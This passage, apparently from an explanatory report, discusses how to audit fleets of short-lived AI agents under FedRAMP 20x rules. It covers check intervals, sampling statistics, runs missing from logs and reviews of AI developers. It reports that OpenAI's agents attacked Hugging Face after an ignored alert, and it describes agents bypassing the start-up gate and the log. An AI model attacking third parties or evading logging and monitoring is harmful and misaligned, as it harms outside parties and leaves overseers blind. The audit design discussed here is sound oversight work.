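FedRAMP's current rules set the maximum time between checks. The classes in the table replaced the older impact levels, and Schellman (2026) matches each class to its older level.

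| Certification | Former impact level | Hardware, software and code | Policies, procedures and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x Class B | Low | 7 days | 3 months |
| 20x Class C | Moderate | 3 days | 3 months |
| Rev5 Class C | Moderate | 1 month | 3 months |
| Rev5 Class D | High | 1 month | 3 months |

The 20x intervals are the same as in the pilot, and FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), which has entries up to 1 December, lists no change to them. The rules set no such interval for 20x services in Class D, the strictest class. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the vulnerability rules, which include these intervals, become mandatory on 7 December, and the rest of the Consolidated Rules follow on 1 January 2027.

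FedRAMP relaxed a related rule in October. Class B providers no longer have to publish historical measurements for each indicator, though they still should. Publication remains mandatory for Class C providers, and FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires up to a year of daily data from them, including whether their validation was working. But the Aurite component that verified nothing for fifty days would have had a perfect record, so an assessor should ask for the number of items each check examined as well as its status.

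Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), providers must also send their government customers a summary report every three months. An independent assessor examines every indicator in Classes B to D at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to review the safeguards themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots.

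The pilot's rules were more explicit. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* forbade assessors to rely on screenshots and other static output, except to judge the process that produced it. Assessors had to test whether the validation process was effective, complete and protected from tampering, and whether it covered everything it should. The 2026 rules for assessors don't repeat this list, although FedRAMP's guidance says 20x assessments examine providers' validation systems. The company's assessor should keep using the list, because a check can be accurate and still cover almost none of the week's agents.

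### Pilot results and criticism

The first pilot, at the Low level, ran from April to September 2025 and received 26 complete submissions. FedRAMP had not expected so many and reviewed only 13 during the pilot. Their quality ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing", according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. A second pilot, at the Moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP granted the first authorisations on 6 March and six more by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026).

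FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that its approach could show a service's security in near real time and improve overall security. The pilots support the claim about speed better than the one about security. They show that providers can automate much of their evidence and that FedRAMP can certify services using that evidence. But neither pilot's recap reports how many flaws the automated checks found or missed, or compares security incidents at 20x and Rev5 services.

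Assessors in the second pilot were also unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. FedRAMP acknowledges that they need more guidance.

Teuscher's experience was favourable. His team needed only one or two full-time engineers, with help from AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. The programme aimed to automate validation for more than 80% of requirements, but participants still checked some indicators by hand and at a single point in time. Teuscher was a participant and had previously worked for a company that sells compliance software, so his account isn't independent.

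When the government announced 20x, Laughton (2025) asked in *FedRAMP 20X* whether it was a bold vision or a risky bet, and argued that automated compliance left questions unanswered. She is an executive at Coalfire, which sells compliance advice and so has an interest in how much of this work providers can automate.

A more serious criticism is that cloud companies hire and pay the firms that assess them. ProPublica pointed to this as a potential conflict of interest, and found that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. That authorisation wasn't part of 20x, but the potential conflict remains under 20x because nearly every provider still hires its own assessor. FedRAMP performs assessments itself only in extremely rare cases.

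### Whether a three-day check is continuous

Under FedRAMP's definition, a "persistent" activity may happen irregularly and may include waiting periods. FedRAMP adds that the term matches the "historical misuse" of "continuous" in federal security policies. This definition is more accurate than the phrase "continuous validation model", which FedRAMP uses in its introduction to the indicators.

If the company checks only the agents that are running, once every three days, the earlier scan formula gives each agent a one in 720 chance of being checked.

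Using complete event records, a provider can compare the image, permissions and credential lifetime of all 30,000 agents that start in those three days with the approved template. This is a far better check, but FedRAMP doesn't clearly require it. Providers may use representative samples where appropriate, so a provider could plausibly meet the three-day interval by examining a few running copies.

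If a fault appears in one of the company's templates just after a complete check, about 2,500 agents will start with that fault before the next check. The company therefore still needs checks that run before each risky action.

These checks also work better for configuration than for behaviour. Software can easily check whether an agent's credential expired after seven minutes, but someone or something has to examine the payment and the invoice to tell whether the agent matched them correctly. Most of the indicators concern configuration, access, logging, recovery and the review of procedures. A company could do well on all of these while its agents often made mistakes using access they were supposed to have.

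FedRAMP's definition of "deterministic telemetry" shows how hard behaviour is to measure. It covers verifiable data taken directly from an authoritative source, such as a record of a system's configuration or behaviour, and excludes anything generated by an AI model. A log entry showing that an agent emailed a bank record could qualify, but a model's opinion that the email was suspicious could not. The exclusion is sensible, since monitoring models miss things and attackers can manipulate them. The company's staff don't have time to read 30,000 transcripts every three days, but the company can still use a model to choose which ones they should read, as long as it doesn't report the model's opinions as measurements.

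### Tracing 60 runs out of 70,000

To examine behaviour, the auditor can draw 60 runs at random from the week's log of 70,000. The auditor should make the draw after the week ends, so that nobody can prepare the chosen runs, and decide beforehand what counts as a failure. For each run, the auditor then checks four things:

1. **Template.** The image, prompt and tools recorded at start-up match an approved version.
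2. **Approval.** Someone other than the template's author approved that version before the run started.
3. **Permissions.** The agent's credential allowed no more than its template and parent did, and the logs of the ledger and bank-record services show no other access.
4. **Outcome.** The transcript, ledger and invoices show that the agent did what the customer asked and nothing harmful.

Suppose one of the runs is a reconciliation agent that started at 10:02 on Monday from version 31. The version went live at 9:00, but its approval is dated 15:00, so the run fails the auditor's test even if the agent did its job perfectly. The auditor can then search the whole log for the same fault and will find about 208 agents that started from version 31 in the six hours before anyone approved it.

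Software can do nearly all the work in the first three checks for all 70,000 runs. The auditor then repeats those checks by hand on the 60, mainly to see whether the software gets the right answers. FedRAMP's guidance similarly recommends complete sets of automated checks where they answer the question, and sampling where a full review is impossible or would add little. The company needs a sample most for checking outcomes. At 20 minutes each, reading 60 runs takes 20 hours, while reading all 70,000 would take more than 23,000 hours.

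If all 60 runs are clean, the formula for clean test runs gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The company could therefore have had up to about 3,400 faulty runs that week. The next table shows how easily a sample of this size can miss them:

| Faulty runs in the week | Share of all runs | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
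| 70 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 700 | 1% | 45% |
| 3,500 | 5% | 95% |

Sixty clean runs are decent evidence that the controls usually work, but very little evidence about rare failures. Those can be serious, since one leaked set of bank records might matter more than a thousand late approvals. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 4.9%, assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound rises to 9.7%.

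If the auditor samples 60 runs every week for a year and all 3,120 are clean, the upper bound on the average failure rate falls to about 0.1%, or 3,500 failed runs in the year. This bound holds even if the failure rate changes from week to week, but it applies only to the yearly average, so all 3,500 failures could have happened in the same week.

The weekly sample has only about an 11% chance of including a template that runs 20 times a day. The auditor should therefore draw separate samples from rare templates and from runs that could do the most damage, such as those with permission to change customers' records.

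### When runs are missing from the log

Suppose 700 agents bypassed both the start-up gate and the log that week. The auditor could examine every logged run, not just a sample, and find nothing wrong, because those agents aren't in the log. The missing runs probably aren't typical either, since whatever lets an agent avoid the gate may also let it avoid the log.

The auditor therefore also needs a sample from outside the log. They could draw 60 corrections made by agents from the ledger and look in the log for the run behind each one. If all 60 are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that unlogged agents made fewer than 4.9% of all the agent corrections in the ledger. Matching every correction automatically, as the company can do each day, gives a much better answer if the matching software works. The auditor can also compare the log with the model provider's usage records, which the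 company can't edit.

None of these tests will find an agent that worked only with systems whose records nobody compared. The auditor should therefore list the compared records in the report and give a failure rate for logged runs only.

### Reviews of AI developers

AI developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their models, tools and test environments change between reviews. Several arrangements already exist or are on the way. They differ mainly in who looks, and when:

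| Arrangement | Who looks, and when | What it could detect between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| System card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards | The developer, sometimes with outside testers, before release | Nothing, because it describes the version tested |
| Annual audit under Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, once a year from 2028 | Nothing at the time, though the next audit may find past failures in the records |
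| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Problems in whatever logs, alerts and decisions they can see |
| EU AI Act rules on substantial modification | Whoever assesses the system, after a major change | Risks from changes that the provider recognises as major |
| EU AI Act post-market monitoring | The provider, throughout the system's life | Failures in use, if the provider collects the right data |

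The alert that OpenAI received two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face is a useful test of these arrangements. A system card published before the attack could not have described it. An annual auditor could have found the alert in the records and criticised the decision to continue testing, but probably not until months later.

An embedded evaluator might have questioned that decision before the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to accept such evaluators, and this is the only arrangement in the table that could have an outsider present early enough to do so. But an evaluator could have misjudged the agents' messages, as OpenAI's own leaders did. An evaluator's usefulness also depends heavily on what they may see and publish, which Anthropic's redactions limited in METR's case. Companies can also withdraw a pledge more easily than they can escape a legal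 duty.

The EU rules cover high-risk systems, which probably don't include the company's bookkeeping agents. Suppose the company also sold an agent that screens job applicants, a use the Act classes as high-risk. Once these duties apply, the company would need a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the original assessment covered a catalogue of 20 tools, a new combination of five might count as planned even if nobody had tested it. If a remote tool changed without notice, the company might not know there was a change to assess.

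Post-market monitoring partly makes up for this, because the provider has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. This monitoring starts only once a system is on the market or in service, so it wouldn't cover a developer's tests of an unreleased model. The Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. If a provider kept them no longer than that, an annual auditor would find half the year's logs missing.

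### Why periodic audits are still worth keeping

FedRAMP's final rules for 20x require assessors to examine every indicator each year, even when a company has good monitoring. The earlier draft, *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, proposed narrower follow-up assessments, limited to significant changes since the last one. These would have taken place every 12 months at the Low level and every nine months at Moderate.

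The broader version is better for short-lived agents. An annual audit will almost never coincide with a given agent, but the start-up gate, identity service and log may run for years, so the audit can examine them. These parts change slowly enough for infrequent reviews to suit them, and all the fast checks depend on them.

The people who build an automated check decide what it looks for. If they forget that a saved sandbox can bypass the gate when it resumes, the check will probably miss this too, and it will report success every three days until someone else looks. An outside auditor may notice the omission because they don't share the builders' assumptions. An auditor can also ask questions that software handles badly, such as whether a template's owner still works at the company, or whether staff who receive an alert at night feel able to stop a profitable service.

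Audits are costly, and companies can prepare for them in ways that make their controls look better than they usually are. FedRAMP's second recap lists, among the benefits of 20x, an end to the rush to finish paperwork before an audit. Unannounced tests and samples drawn from the whole year also make last-minute preparation less useful. The conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its auditor is harder to remove, but a regulator or a group of customers could choose the auditor even if the company still paid.

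The company shouldn't always wait for the annual audit, either. FedRAMP separates routine changes from transformative ones, which bring substantial new risks and need an in-depth assessment. A weekly revision of a prompt would usually be routine. Letting the orchestrator choose each agent's tools would be transformative, and if the company made that change in March and waited for an audit in December, about 2.7 million agents would run before the auditor assessed it.
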